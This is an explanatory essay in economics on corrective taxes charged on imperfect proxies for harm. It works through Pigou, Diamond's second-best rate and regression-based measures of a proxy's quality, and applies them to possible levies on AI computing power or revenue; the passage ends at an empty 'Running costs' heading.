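# Corrective taxation through imperfect proxies for harm

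## What is a corrective tax, and why is it often charged on a proxy?

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms people who have no part in it. It is meant to make those who decide how much of the activity to do take that harm into account. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou (1877–1959). Duties on tobacco, alcohol and motor fuel are familiar examples, but they rarely fall on the harm itself. A driver pays by the litre of petrol, although the harm to other people comes from exhaust and congestion. Smokers pay by the packet, whether or not anyone else breathes the smoke. Litres and packets are proxies, which are measurable quantities that a government taxes in place of a harm it cannot measure. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same difficulty, and possible proxies for its harm include computing power, revenue and tokens, the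 fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

### External harm and Pigou's remedy

An external harm is a cost that an activity imposes on third parties and that its price leaves out. Pigou wrote of such harms as "uncharged disservices" in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. His examples include a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the next estate, a factory that spoils a residential area, and cars that wear out the roads. A contract between buyer and seller won't fix the problem, because the injured person is not party to it. Pigou proposed that the state intervene with "bounties and taxes".

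The observation predates Pigou. Medema (2020), in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, traces it to nineteenth-century writers such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who hesitated to recommend state action because they feared it would do more harm than the problem itself. Economists paid the subject almost no attention for three decades after 1920, and treated it as a practical matter only when they turned to environmental and urban problems.

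An example in *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's online textbook, shows how a corrective tax works. A factory that makes robots stands next to a dormitory where night-shift nurses sleep by day. Robots sell for $340. The first costs the factory about $100 to make, and each further one costs $2 more than the last. The factory makes 120 robots, because the next one would cost more to make than it sells for. The harm from the noise rises by $1 with each robot, from about $80 for the 80th to $120 for the 120th. Counting both production and noise, the 120th robot costs society $460 but is worth $340 to its buyer.

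Full cost equals price at 80 robots, which is the best quantity. Each of the next 40 robots costs more than it is worth, and the gap grows from almost nothing just past the 80th to $120 at the 120th. These gaps form a triangle with an area of ½ × 40 × $120, or $2,400. This is the deadweight loss, the net benefit lost when an activity is above or below the level at which its full costs equal its benefits. A tax of $80 a robot removes the loss because the factory then keeps $260 from each sale and stops at 80.

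| | No tax | Tax of $80 | Tax of $160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots made | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Factory's surplus after tax | $14,400 | $6,400 | $1,600 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Harm to the nurses | $7,200 | $3,200 | $800 |
| Net benefit to society | $7,200 | $9,600 | $7,200 |

The $80 tax costs the factory $8,000, spares the nurses $4,000 of harm and raises $6,400 for the treasury, a net gain of $2,400. The tax payment is a transfer, so the gain comes entirely from the 40 robots that the factory no longer makes. The nurses hear less noise but receive no money. At $160, double the right rate, output falls to 40 robots, and society goes without robots worth more than their full cost. That loses $2,400 relative to the $80 tax, so society is as well off as with no tax.

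The right tax per unit equals the external harm from one more unit at the best quantity for society. A producer who pays a tax of x per unit expands output until private marginal cost (the producer's cost of one more unit) plus x equals the price. At the best quantity, private marginal cost plus the external harm of one more unit equals the price, so the producer chooses that quantity when x equals the harm there. If every unit does the same harm, the authority needs to know only that figure. If the harm per unit rises with output, the authority must also work out the best quantity. In a second example, from CORE Econ, pesticide from banana plantations poisons a fishery, and the external cost rises from $50 a ton at zero output to $275 at the untaxed output of 80,000 tons. The best quantity is 38,000 tons, and the right tax is $105 a ton.

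### Base and rate

Every tax requires separate choices of a base, which is the quantity taxed, and a rate, which is the charge per unit of that base. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, gives electricity use as an example of a base, with a rate in dollars per kilowatt-hour.

Whether a tax on a proxy charges the right amount depends on three quantities. The harm per unit, h, is the external harm, in money, from one more unit of an activity by a given source, such as one more kilometre driven by a given car. The proxy content, f, is the amount of the proxy in that unit, perhaps 0.08 litres of petrol. The levy rate, t, is the charge per unit of the proxy. The source pays t × f for each unit of activity, so at 50 cents a litre this car pays 4 cents a kilometre. The payment is right when t × f = h. For a single source, the authority can achieve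 this with any proxy by setting t = h / f. A uniform rate is right for many sources only if h / f is the same for all of them.

Petrol use is a close proxy for carbon dioxide emissions but a poor one for congestion. The carbon in a fuel goes into the air when it burns, and removing it from the exhaust has been too costly to be practical, so a tax on the carbon in fuel is nearly a tax on carbon dioxide. But a litre burnt on an empty country road delays nobody. In *Environmental Taxes*, Fullerton, Leicester and Smith consider congestion by far the largest external cost of motoring and find that fuel use bears little relation to it.

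The tax base also determines which changes in behavior reduce the tax owed. If installing a filter does not change the tax, raising the rate will not lead polluters to install filters.

### Kinds of proxy

A tax on measured pollution reduces it through two effects, which Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001) separate in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*. In the substitution effect, firms change their methods and pollute less per unit. In the output effect, higher prices reduce sales. The substitution effect is abatement, which means less harm per unit of activity rather than less activity. Proxies differ mostly in how much abatement they reward.

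Output is the crudest tax base. Some European countries have charged factories for effluent at an assumed industry-wide rate per unit of product, so a firm that cleaned up its waste water paid as much as before. Such a charge can reduce pollution only by reducing output. In the general-equilibrium model of Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, introducing a tax on emissions raises welfare by more than twice as much as introducing one on output.

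Taxing an input can work better than taxing the final product if the harm comes from the input. In a real case similar to CORE Econ's banana example, growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used the pesticide chlordecone although alternatives existed. A tax on bananas would have reduced the crop without changing how growers sprayed it, whereas a tax on chlordecone would have given them a reason to switch to an alternative. A tax on petrol, which is also an input, works only partly because it encourages people to drive less but not to fit equipment that cleans the exhaust from each litre.

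A government can also tax an attribute of a product. In 1992, ten members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, varied their one-time sales taxes on cars according to features such as weight, fuel efficiency or the lack of a catalytic converter. Such a tax affects which car people buy, but not how far they drive it after they have paid.

The proxy most loosely linked to the harm is a related good, one that people use together with the harmful thing or instead of it. Several governments taxed lead-free petrol more lightly than leaded to encourage motorists to switch. A charge for owning a car, rather than driving it, also targets a related good. In the founding text on corrective taxes, Pigou cites Britain's petrol duty and motor-car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads, as applying the principle "in a very incomplete and partial manner".

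### Why governments do not tax the harm itself

The most common reason for taxing a proxy is the cost of measuring the harm itself. Fullerton, Leicester and Smith point out that a sale is easy to tax because the other party's invoice confirms it. Pollution has no buyer whose records could confirm the amount, and a firm can dump waste in secret. A duty on an input such as motor fuel avoids this problem because the tax authority can collect it from a few oil companies with good records instead of from drivers. Measurement problems can be reduced. Sweden began charging large heat and power producers roughly 40 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides they actually emitted. It charged plants without meters using a standard emission rate set above typical levels, which gave them a reason to install meters.

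Other harms are diffuse. Damage from second-hand smoke depends on who is nearby and whether they are indoors, as *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) notes, but cigarette taxes are uniform. Harm may also come late. Chlordecone first appeared on a list of carcinogens in 1979, France banned it in 1993, and it will probably stay in the islands' soil for 700 years. A tax assessed at the time of spraying could not have been based on visible damage.

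Sometimes a tax is due before anyone knows whether harm will occur. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, uses the example of oil tankers. The expected harm of a voyage (the chance of a spill times the damage it would do) depends on the strength of the hull and on the fisheries and beaches along the route. Shavell assumes that no authority can base a tax on all of these factors, so the tax is based on the amount of oil shipped. An owner who trains the crew or installs sonar then pays the same tax as one who does neither, so in Shavell's model owners who face only the tax take no precautions.

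An alternative to a corrective tax is liability, which makes injurers pay after harm occurs. Liability rewards precautions and requires a court to measure only the harm that happened. It falls short when victims cannot trace the harm to whoever caused it, when each loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit, or when the injurer could not pay. Shavell concludes that the law should use liability as fully as possible and tax only the expected harm that lawsuits miss. Taxes then have a narrower role than Pigou gave them, though it may still be a large one for harms that are hard to trace.

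AI harms vary widely on these points. Utilities already meter the electricity and water that data centres use, although a gallon of water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. The harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks is much harder to measure, because the victims are scattered among firms, governments and infrastructure operators, and some of the cost, such as extra security spending, falls on organisations that nobody has attacked. Even after an attack, it is difficult to attribute the harm, because the attacker also brought skills and other tools, and one company may have trained the model while another adapted it and a third sold access. Faivre and Cen note that it is also hard to forecast which capabilities people will exploit, or who will exploit them.

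For a rare catastrophe, such as loss of control over an AI system or its use to build a biological weapon, the main obstacle to taxing expected harm is estimating the probability. There are too few past cases to work from, and Faivre and Cen call the estimates inherently speculative. A tax on the realised harm would come too late to prevent it, and no developer could pay it. A tax charged before the harm occurs must be based on something observable at that point, which means a proxy.

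### Changing conduct and raising money

A tax can have a purpose other than correction, and a tax base that suits one purpose can be useless for another. Faivre and Cen distinguish three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to pay for public oversight, and to redistribute AI's costs and gains.

They argue that the base of a corrective tax should be the harmful activity or its closest measurable proxy, and that it must be something the payer can still reduce. For example, a tax on the electricity a data centre uses rewards efficiency, while a tax on the capacity it reserves rewards steady demand. If the aim is redistribution, the base can be profits or revenue, even if these don't track any particular harmful act. A tax on profits from image generators could support illustrators who have lost work, but it would do little to change how developers gather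 training data. If the aim is oversight, the base should be the scale or type of activity that regulators need to watch, such as very large training runs. American tobacco regulation already works partly this way, since it is funded by fees from the firms it covers.

Many environmental taxes are designed to raise revenue rather than to correct harm. The United States, for example, set its Superfund taxes on petroleum and 42 chemical feedstocks to raise a specified sum for cleaning up contaminated sites. These taxes may discourage some purchases, but a chemical firm doesn't reduce its tax bill by stopping its spills.

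This distinction matters for the largest AI risks, for which Faivre and Cen suggest taxing profits above an ordinary level. They accept that such taxes do not price any particular harm at the margin. The case for such a tax depends on how the government spends the revenue, and unless the law earmarks it, none of it has to go to protection. A corrective tax is justified by the behavior it changes. In the robot market, the $2,400 gain comes from the factory making fewer robots that cost more than they are worth, regardless of how the treasury spends the $6,400 it collects.

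A levy can both fund useful spending and change conduct, as Pigou's petrol duty did, but spending the money well does not make a poor proxy better at changing conduct. A tax on a proxy does good when it leads harmful sources to cut back, but it does damage when it leads harmless or useful ones to do so, so its effect on conduct can be better or worse than having no tax. Jacobsen and colleagues measure how much of the ideal tax's gain an imperfect tax captures. For a levy on computing power or revenue, a more basic question is how good the proxy must be for the tax to be better than no tax.

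## What single rate is best when the same unit does unequal harm?

The gain from a proxy tax depends on its rate as well as its base. When a unit of some activity does more harm from one source than from another, a uniform rate charges some sources too little and others too much, and the authority can only balance the two errors. Peter Diamond worked out how to balance them in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), which deals with crowded facilities such as roads, where everyone pays the same price although some users delay others more. The second-best rate, t*, is the uniform rate that does the most good.

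### The response-weighted average

Suppose first that each source's activity depends only on the price it pays. Source i does xᵢ units, which are worth Bᵢ(xᵢ) to it in money. Each unit costs p to provide and does external harm hᵢ. The authority adds a surcharge t to the price of every unit, and each source expands until one more unit is worth exactly p + t to it. The net benefit to society is

W(t) = Σ [Bᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ − hᵢ·xᵢ]

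The surcharge payments drop out because they are a transfer. Now let rᵢ be the source's response, meaning the number of units it gives up when the surcharge rises by 1. The last unit it gives up was worth p + t, cost p to provide and did harm hᵢ, so losing it changes society's net benefit by hᵢ − t. Adding up over all sources gives

W′(t) = Σ rᵢ·(hᵢ − t)

which is zero when

t* = Σ rᵢ·hᵢ / Σ rᵢ

The best surcharge is therefore an average of the harms per unit, weighted by each source's response to price. How much a source consumes has no direct effect on its weight. If responses or harms vary with the surcharge, the authority has to use their values at t*.

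An invented example shows how much the weights matter. One source does harm of 2 per unit and the other 10, so the simple average is 6. The gains in the table are relative to no tax and are calculated assuming that each source's response is the same at every rate and that neither source shuts down.

| | Mild source responds more | Harmful source responds more |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the source with harm 2 | 4 | 1 |
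| Response of the source with harm 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Best single rate | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Gain at the best rate | 32.4 | 176.4 |
| Gain at a rate of 6 | 18 | 162 |

In the first case t* = (4 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 3.6. From that rate, a small increase would make the mild source cut four units for each one the harmful source cuts. Each of those four units was worth 1.6 more than its full cost, so cutting them loses 6.4. The harmful source's unit cost society 6.4 more than it was worth, so cutting it gains 6.4 and the two effects cancel. At a rate of 6, the same calculation gives a loss of 16 and a gain of 4, so the rate is too high.

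A harmful source that barely responds to the tax lowers the best rate, because charging it more raises money without preventing much harm. If the harmful source doesn't respond at all, the best rate is 2, even if that source does harm of 1,000 per unit. Any higher rate would only drive out activity by the mild source that is worth more than the harm it does. t* can therefore be low even when the harm is very large.

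*Tax design in the alcohol market* (Griffith, O'Connell and Smith, 2018) writes this rule as the simple average harm plus a correction equal to the covariance between harm and response divided by the average response. In the example, the correction is −2.4 in the first case and +2.4 in the second. The correction is zero if all sources do the same harm, if all respond equally, or if harm and response are uncorrelated. The uniform rate does as well as individual rates only if all sources do the same harm.

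The formula leaves out several things a finance ministry would care about. Griffith and colleagues assume that sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers, that a pound counts equally whoever gains or loses it, and that the government has no revenue target to meet. Gauthier and Henriet (2023) point out in *Targeting taxes on local externalities* that Diamond also assumed the government leaves all harmless goods untaxed.

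The rule carries over to a levy on a proxy. If a source uses fᵢ of the proxy in each unit of activity, it pays t × fᵢ per unit, and the best rate becomes

t* = Σ rᵢ·fᵢ·hᵢ / Σ rᵢ·fᵢ²

The best single rate is an average of harm per unit of the proxy, hᵢ/fᵢ, weighted by how much each source cuts its use of the proxy when the rate rises. A source that does its harm with little of the proxy therefore has little influence on the rate. Suppose two sources each do harm of 10 per unit of activity and respond equally to price, but the first uses 1 unit of the proxy per unit of activity and the second uses 0.1. The best rate is about 10.9. The first source then pays slightly more than its harm, while the second pays 1.09 per unit of activity, about a tenth of its harm.

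### Do the worst sources respond least?

Alcohol shows why the responses need careful measurement. *Designing alcohol taxes* (British Academy, 2017), which summarises earlier work by Griffith and colleagues, reports that British households buying more than 35 portions of alcohol per adult per week cut their purchases by only 0.7% when all alcohol prices rise by 1%. Households buying fewer than 7 portions cut theirs by more than 2%. Heavy drinkers tend to switch to another drink when the price of one rises, and are less willing to give up alcohol altogether. They probably also do more harm with each additional drink. On these percentages alone, alcohol seems to fit the first column of the table.

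But the weights in Diamond's rule are responses in units, and heavy drinkers cut more units per household. A 1% price rise removes about a quarter of a portion a week for each adult in a household that buys 35 portions, and about a seventh of a portion in one that buys 7. Heavy-drinking households are much rarer, though. Griffith and colleagues divide their sample into five groups that each buy a fifth of all the alcohol, with 64% of households in the lightest group and 3% in the heaviest. If the percentages above held for these two groups, the lightest would cut about three times as many units in total as the heaviest, and so would have three times the weight.

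On these figures, t* is below the average harm per portion sold but above the average across households, most of which drink little. Whether unresponsive heavy drinkers lower the best rate therefore depends on which average it is compared with. The British Academy's summary describes Diamond's rate as the average incremental harm across drinkers, which is exact only if harm and response are unrelated.

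Other markets show different patterns. Knittel and Sandler found in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* that drivers of more polluting cars respond more to the price of petrol. For France, Gauthier and Henriet estimate that the ideal corrective tax on motor fuel would be 163% of the pre-tax price for urban households and 78% for rural ones. They attribute 115 percentage points of the actual 131% tax to correction, and find that this part reflects average harm, with no adjustment for differences in response. They infer the harms by assuming that the French tax system is already the best available, rather than measuring them directly, so their figures describe the harms that would justify the existing taxes.

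### When restraining one source draws in another

When a driver stays off a crowded road, the journey gets quicker for everyone else, and some of them will drive more as a result. The derivation above assumes that this doesn't happen. Gauthier and Henriet make the same assumption for fuel, because pollution probably affects what people buy much less than prices and incomes do. That is reasonable for exhaust fumes but not for congestion, where the harm is that each driver makes driving less attractive to others.

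Diamond used a two-person example to show how far interaction can change the answer. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of teaching notes from MIT, gives the details. The first person's benefit is √x₁, less one third for every unit the second person consumes. The second person's benefit is 0.3 × ln(x₂ + 0.9x₁), less 1 for every unit the first consumes. Each unit the first person consumes therefore harms the second, but also substitutes for 0.9 of a unit of the second person's own consumption. Each unit costs 1 to provide, and both people pay a price q = 1 + t.

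Each person buys until one more unit is worth q, which gives

x₁ = 1 / (4q²)  and  x₂ = 0.3/q − 0.225/q²

for any price above 0.75. With no surcharge, q is 1 and the two people consume 0.25 and 0.075 units. The first person's last unit does a net harm of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the second, and the second's does a harm of one third to the first. Both harms are real, so a surcharge seems called for.

As the price rises from 1, however, the first person consumes 0.5 fewer units per unit of price, and the second consumes 0.15 more, because the units the first person gives up had been replacing some of the second's. The first change avoids harm of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the second adds harm of 0.15 × ⅓ = 0.05. Neither person loses anything directly from a very small surcharge, because the last unit each bought was worth exactly what it cost, so the overall effect is zero.

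The full calculation confirms it. Substituting the two demands into the sum of benefits less costs gives

W = constant + 0.1/q − 0.2/q² − 0.3 ln q

W′ = −0.1/q² + 0.4/q³ − 0.3/q

At q = 1 the derivative is −0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0. It is positive at lower prices and negative at higher ones, so welfare is highest with no surcharge. A surcharge of 0.25 would reduce the first person's consumption to 0.16, raise the second's to 0.096, and lower their combined net benefit by about 0.015.

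An authority could easily miss this. Suppose it measured the harms correctly, but measured each person's response to price with the other's consumption held fixed. It would find responses of 0.5 and 0.3, set the tax at the response-weighted average of 0.1875, and leave the pair about 0.009 worse off than with no tax. The formula for t* still holds if the responses include each person's reaction to the other, but the weights are then 10/7 for the first person and −3/7 for the second. As Struyven notes, a formula whose weights can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 gives little general guidance. If the second person's units did harm of one half instead of one third, the best policy would be a subsidy of about 0.04.

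The example is contrived, since few nuisances are also such good substitutes for what the victim would have bought. It proves that the best surcharge can be zero even when everyone does harm, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Sensitivity to price and to congestion

Diamond found a more general condition for cases where everyone faces the same level of congestion. Sources differ in how much congestion they add per unit of activity, and each source's demand depends on both the price and the congestion. A surcharge reduces activity, and the lower congestion then attracts some activity back. The best surcharge is below the response-weighted average when the sources that do the most harm per unit tend to be less sensitive to price and more sensitive to congestion than the rest. These sources hardly react to the surcharge itself, but they increase their activity when congestion falls.

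The condition has a compact form. Let P be the average harm per unit weighted by sensitivity to price, C the average weighted by sensitivity to congestion, and S the total number of units that all sources together give up when congestion rises by one point. If each point of congestion costs everyone together 1 in money, then

t* = P / (1 + S × (C − P))

Interaction makes no difference to the best rate when C equals P. The best rate is below the response-weighted average when C is greater than P and above it when C is smaller.

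Suppose the harms of 2 and 10 in the first column of the table are congestion. For each extra point of congestion, the mild source gives up 0.02 units and the harmful source 0.08. Then P is 3.6, C is 8.4 and S is 0.1, so the best rate falls from 3.6 to about 2.4. Once congestion adjusts, the harmful source's response to the surcharge shrinks from 1 to about 0.2, because the clearer road brings back most of the activity that the surcharge had removed. The mild source's response shrinks only from 4 to 3.8.

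Diamond also considered other ways of relieving congestion, such as road building. He concluded that if the most harmful users are the ones a clear road attracts, the government should stop spending while the direct benefit of another improvement still exceeds its cost. The surcharge is too low to cover the harm these users do when they return, and that harm offsets part of the benefit.

*Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* (Rothschild and Scheuer, 2015) shows that interaction can also justify a higher rate of income tax. In the paper's model, people earn money both from productive work and from rent-seeking, which is capturing wealth that others created. The government can't tell the two apart, so it taxes total income as a proxy for rent-seeking. A natural first guess for the rate is the share of income that comes from rent-seeking, multiplied by the share of rent-seeking income that is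 a cost to others.

This guess is right only if a fall in rent-seeking leaves the relative rewards of the two activities unchanged, or if people don't shift between them. If rent-seekers mostly take from one another, a tax that discourages some of them makes rent-seeking more profitable for the rest, so the best rate is lower than the guess and can be zero if people shift easily enough. If rent-seekers mostly take from productive workers, discouraging them makes productive work relatively more rewarding, so the best rate is higher than the guess. In an earlier version of the work, Rothschild and Scheuer (2011) find that top tax rates can remain modest even if every high earner is an unproductive rent-seeker, because their efforts keep the returns low for others who might join them.

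Using American data from 2014, with law and finance as proxies for rent-seeking, Rothschild and Scheuer find that these indirect effects can be about as large as the corrective tax. Even an accurate estimate of the total harm would therefore leave a wide range of possible rates. The authority would also need to know who bears the harm and how they would react to relief from it.

We can infer from these results that if a rival expands when one AI developer cuts back, the best tax rate depends on how much each developer's activity changes after the other has reacted. If the rival does more harm per unit, the best rate is below the response-weighted average, and it falls to zero once the harm the rival adds equals the harm the first developer avoids.

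## How closely must a proxy track harm to beat no tax?

Diamond's rule gives the best rate for a chosen tax base, but not how much good the tax does at that rate. Jacobsen and colleagues worked that out in a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. In their model, products differ in how much harm they do per unit, and the government can vary the tax only with some attribute of the product, such as a car's official fuel rating. They compare the best tax of this kind with an ideal tax on each product's harm.

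### Loss grows with the square of the error

Suppose the tax on one product is too high by e, and people buy r fewer units for each increase of 1 in the price. They then buy r × e units too few. As with the robots, the deadweight loss is a triangle, and its area is ½ × r × e². A tax that is too low by e leads people to buy r × e units too many and causes the same loss. An error of 4 therefore causes sixteen times the loss of an error of 1.

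With several products, buyers can also switch between them, and the formula becomes

Loss = ½ × Σⱼ Σₖ rⱼₖ·eⱼ·eₖ

where rⱼₖ is the number of units of product j that buyers give up when the tax on product k rises by 1. It is negative if they switch from k to j. Anyone using the full formula for a market of 100 products would need 10,000 of these responses, and hardly any market has such data.

Jacobsen and colleagues show that under three assumptions the loss is proportional to Σe², the sum of the squared errors. The best tax minimizes this sum, so it follows the ordinary regression line through a plot of each product's harm against its proxy content. The height of the line at a product's proxy content is the best tax on that product, and the vertical gap between the product and the line is the error in its tax.

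The regression also produces R², the share of the variation in harm that the line explains, which measures how much of the possible gain the tax captures. Calculating it requires data on harm and the proxy but not on demand, because demand responses scale the loss under every policy by the same factor. The paper's four applications cover fuel ratings, electricity prices, car lifespans and refrigerator locations.

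### What happens when the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that taxes don't change each product's harm per unit. The robot factory violates it, since each further robot does more harm than the last. A tax of $160 there is $80 too high and removes 40 robots too many, so the formula gives a loss of ½ × ½ × 80², or $1,600. The actual loss is $2,400, because at the lower output the last robot does only $40 of harm, which is $120 less than the tax. The formula also understates the loss from having no tax by a third, so in this case the break-even rate is unaffected.

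Abatement also violates the assumption, and the resulting problem is more serious. If producers could fit filters, an ideal tax on the harm would gain more than the formula allows for, but a tax on a proxy that ignores filters would not. The proxy would therefore achieve a smaller share of the possible gain than the regression suggests. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their benchmark, since even a perfectly set tax on new cars does not lead owners to scrap old ones at the right time.

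The second assumption is that a 1-unit rise in tax has the same effect on purchases at every rate between the actual tax and the ideal one. Otherwise, the formula is still a good approximation for small errors, and an analyst can simulate the market for large ones.

The third assumption has two parts. The first is that errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly each product's buyers respond to its price. If they are related, the best tax is still a regression line, but weighted by those responses, as in Diamond's rule. The second is that buyers are no more likely to switch between products with similar errors than between products with different ones. If this doesn't hold, the best tax comes from a regression that uses the full set of 10,000 responses.

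Even without those responses, the direction of the bias in R² is sometimes clear. If close substitutes tend to have similar errors, the proxy tax does better than R² suggests. For example, if two rival products are both undertaxed by $5, the error doesn't distort the choice between them. If close substitutes tend to have similar proxy content, the tax does worse than R² suggests, because people switch mainly between products that are taxed about the same. Both patterns are common, and their effects can cancel out. Close rivals among cars, for example, tend to be alike in both fuel economy and durability.

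Random errors in the estimates of harm lower R² without biasing the regression line. If noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in measured harm, a measured R² of 0.30 corresponds to a true value of 0.40. A low R² may therefore reflect errors in measuring harm as well as a poor proxy.

### From a uniform tax to no tax

R² measures the gain from varying a tax with the proxy, compared with a uniform tax set at the average harm. An R² of zero means that varying the tax adds nothing, but the uniform tax may still be much better than no tax. R² therefore doesn't measure how much a government with no tax in place would gain by introducing one.

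The comparison with no tax takes a little more algebra, which is worked out here from the same loss formula and does not come from a source. Assume that every source has the same response r and that nobody switches between sources. A source with proxy content f pays t × f per unit, so its error is tf − h. With no tax, its error is its whole harm, h. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the gain from the levy:

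Gain = ½r·[Σh² − Σ(tf − h)²] = r·(t·Σfh − ½t²·Σf²)

Three results follow.

- The best rate is t* = Σfh / Σf², as Diamond's rule gives when responses are equal.
- The gain is zero at a rate of 0 and again at 2t*, so the break-even rate is twice the best rate.
- An ideal tax would gain ½r·Σh², so the share of gain captured at the best rate is (Σfh)² / (Σf²·Σh²).

The share is between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if harm is exactly proportional to proxy content. The response r cancels out of all three results, though it still determines how large the gain is in money.

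A levy at rate t produces a fraction 1 − (1 − t/t*)² of the gain from the best rate, t*. It produces 75% of that gain at either half or one and a half times the best rate, and 19% at a tenth of the best rate. At three times the best rate, the levy causes a net loss three times as large as the gain from the best rate.

### Three developers

The table compares four levies, each at its best rate, for three invented AI developers. A, B and C cause harm of 1, 4 and 10 per unit of activity, respectively, and each has a response of 1.

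| Levy | Charge per unit of activity (A, B, C) | Best rate | Break-even rate | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy content 2, 3, 5 | 3.4, 5.1, 8.4 | 1.68 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Proxy content 5, 3, 2 | 4.9, 2.9, 1.9 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 31% |
| Equal charge per unit of activity | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 10 | 64% |
| 3f − 5, with proxy content 2, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 10 | n/a | n/a | 100% |

In the first row, Σfh is 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 10 = 64 and Σf² is 4 + 9 + 25 = 38, so t* is 64/38, or 1.68. Σh² is 117, and 64² / (38 × 117) is 92%. The levy overcharges A and undercharges C, but the errors are small relative to C's harm.

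The second proxy has a correlation of −0.93 with harm, and the most harmful developer uses the least of it. Taxing it at a rate of 0.97 still produces a total gain of 18, or 31% of the 58.5 from an ideal tax. A pays 4.9 for each unit that does harm of 1, and its cutbacks cause a net loss to society of about 7. B's cutbacks produce a gain of about 7.4. C pays less than a fifth of the harm it does, but each unit it gives up did harm of 10, so its small reduction produces a gain of about 17.6. Above a rate of 1.95, the loss from A's excessive cutbacks exceeds the gains from B and C.

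Unequal responses can narrow this margin. If A responds four times as strongly as the others, A gets a weight of 4 in every sum in the formulas. The best rate for the second proxy then falls to 0.46 and the break-even rate to 0.92. A levy of 0.97, the best rate when responses are equal, would be worse than no tax.

The charge of 3f − 5 matches harm exactly because harm in this example happens to equal three times the first proxy's content, minus 5. The −5 is a rebate on every unit of activity, so it changes what each further unit costs the developer. A lump-sum exemption, such as a tax-free allowance of the proxy, would lower the bill but leave developers above the allowance paying 3f on each further unit. The three developers would then pay 6, 9 and 15 at the margin, each 5 too much. The share of gain captured would fall from 100% to 36%, well below the share captured by the plain levy at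 1.68.

To pay the rebate, the authority must count units of activity as well as measure the proxy. This is easy for cars, since the unit is a car. The regression lines in Jacobsen and colleagues' work include a per-car constant of this kind. A levy on a developer's computing power has no such unit unless the law defines one.

The constant explains why R² can be a misleading guide to how well a plain levy performs. The second proxy has an R² of 0.86 because proxy content predicts harm well, but with a negative slope. A tax that follows the regression line would charge about 14.3 per unit of activity, pay back 2.8 per unit of the proxy, and capture 95% of the gain over no tax. A government that can only tax the proxy at a single positive rate would capture 31%.

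### How much correlation is enough?

If every source does net harm, Σfh is positive for any proxy that at least one of them uses. A low enough levy then improves on no tax, even if the proxy is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with harm. People lose almost nothing when they first cut back an activity slightly, because the last unit was barely worth its price to them, but each unit they give up avoids all the harm it would have done. Whether the levy beats no tax therefore depends on its rate as much as on the correlation.

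The correlation determines how much good the levy can do. Write c for the spread of a quantity, measured as its standard deviation divided by its mean, and ρ for the correlation between proxy content and harm. The share of gain captured is then

(1 + ρ·c_f·c_h)² / [(1 + c_f²)·(1 + c_h²)]

When all sources do similar harm and have similar proxy content, both spreads are small and the share is close to 1 whatever the correlation. The correlation matters a great deal when harm is very uneven. If one source in a hundred does all the harm and the levy charges every source equally, the share is 1%. The best rate is then a hundredth of the harmful source's harm per unit, because each small reduction at that source comes with 99 reductions at harmless ones.

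These results hold only if h measures net harm, meaning harm to third parties minus benefits to them. Published research that other firms copy reduces h, for example, but an activity's value to its buyers and sellers does not, because the price already reflects it. If a source's external benefits exceed its external harms, its h is negative and even a small tax on it makes society worse off.

Suppose developer A does net good of 8 per unit while B and C still do harm of 4 and 10. With the first proxy, Σfh falls from 64 to 46, and the levy still helps at a lower rate of 1.21. With the second proxy, Σfh becomes −40 + 12 + 20 = −8. Any positive levy, however low, then does damage, even though the three developers still do net harm on average. The best policy on this base would be a small subsidy. The sum turns negative once A's net benefit passes 6.4 per unit, compared with 31 for the first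 proxy. A good proxy thus gives some protection against being wrong about who does net harm, which is useful for AI because it is disputed whether developers do net harm at all.

Market power works in a similar way. A firm that prices well above its costs already sells too little, and society loses the firm's profit margin on the last unit if that unit is no longer sold. That margin must be subtracted from h before the test applies. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that margins usually change when a tax does, so their formula would need to be modified for these markets.

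Whether or not responses are equal and harms are fixed, a small levy in an otherwise undistorted market does good if it reduces total external harm, including the harm from whatever people do instead. Even a very low levy can therefore backfire if people switch to an untaxed activity that is more harmful.

### When nobody knows who does the harm

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asks what an authority should do to get the best worst-case result when it knows the average harm per unit but has no idea which users cause it. The authority in the model knows how strongly people want the good and can use any price schedule that depends on how much a person consumes.

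The best policy for the worst case is a ceiling on each person's consumption, with no tax below it. In that case, the heaviest users do all the harm, so total harm depends only on how much they consume. A uniform tax would reduce their consumption, but it would also make everyone else cut back, which would not reduce harm. A ceiling restrains only the heaviest users. The United States, for example, limits how much pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine, each buyer may purchase in a month.

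The result changes if the authority knows that keener users tend to do less harm per unit. In the worst case, everyone then does average harm, and the best policy is a uniform tax equal to that average. The authority doesn't need to know the demand for the good to set this tax. If keener users tend to do more harm, the ceiling is best again.

The worst-case standard is demanding because it allows for the possibility that all the harm comes from a vanishingly small group of users. It is still compatible with the case for a low tax. Even in Kang's worst case, a small uniform tax improves on no tax because it makes the heaviest users cut back a little and costs others almost nothing, although it does less well than a ceiling.

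### Running costs

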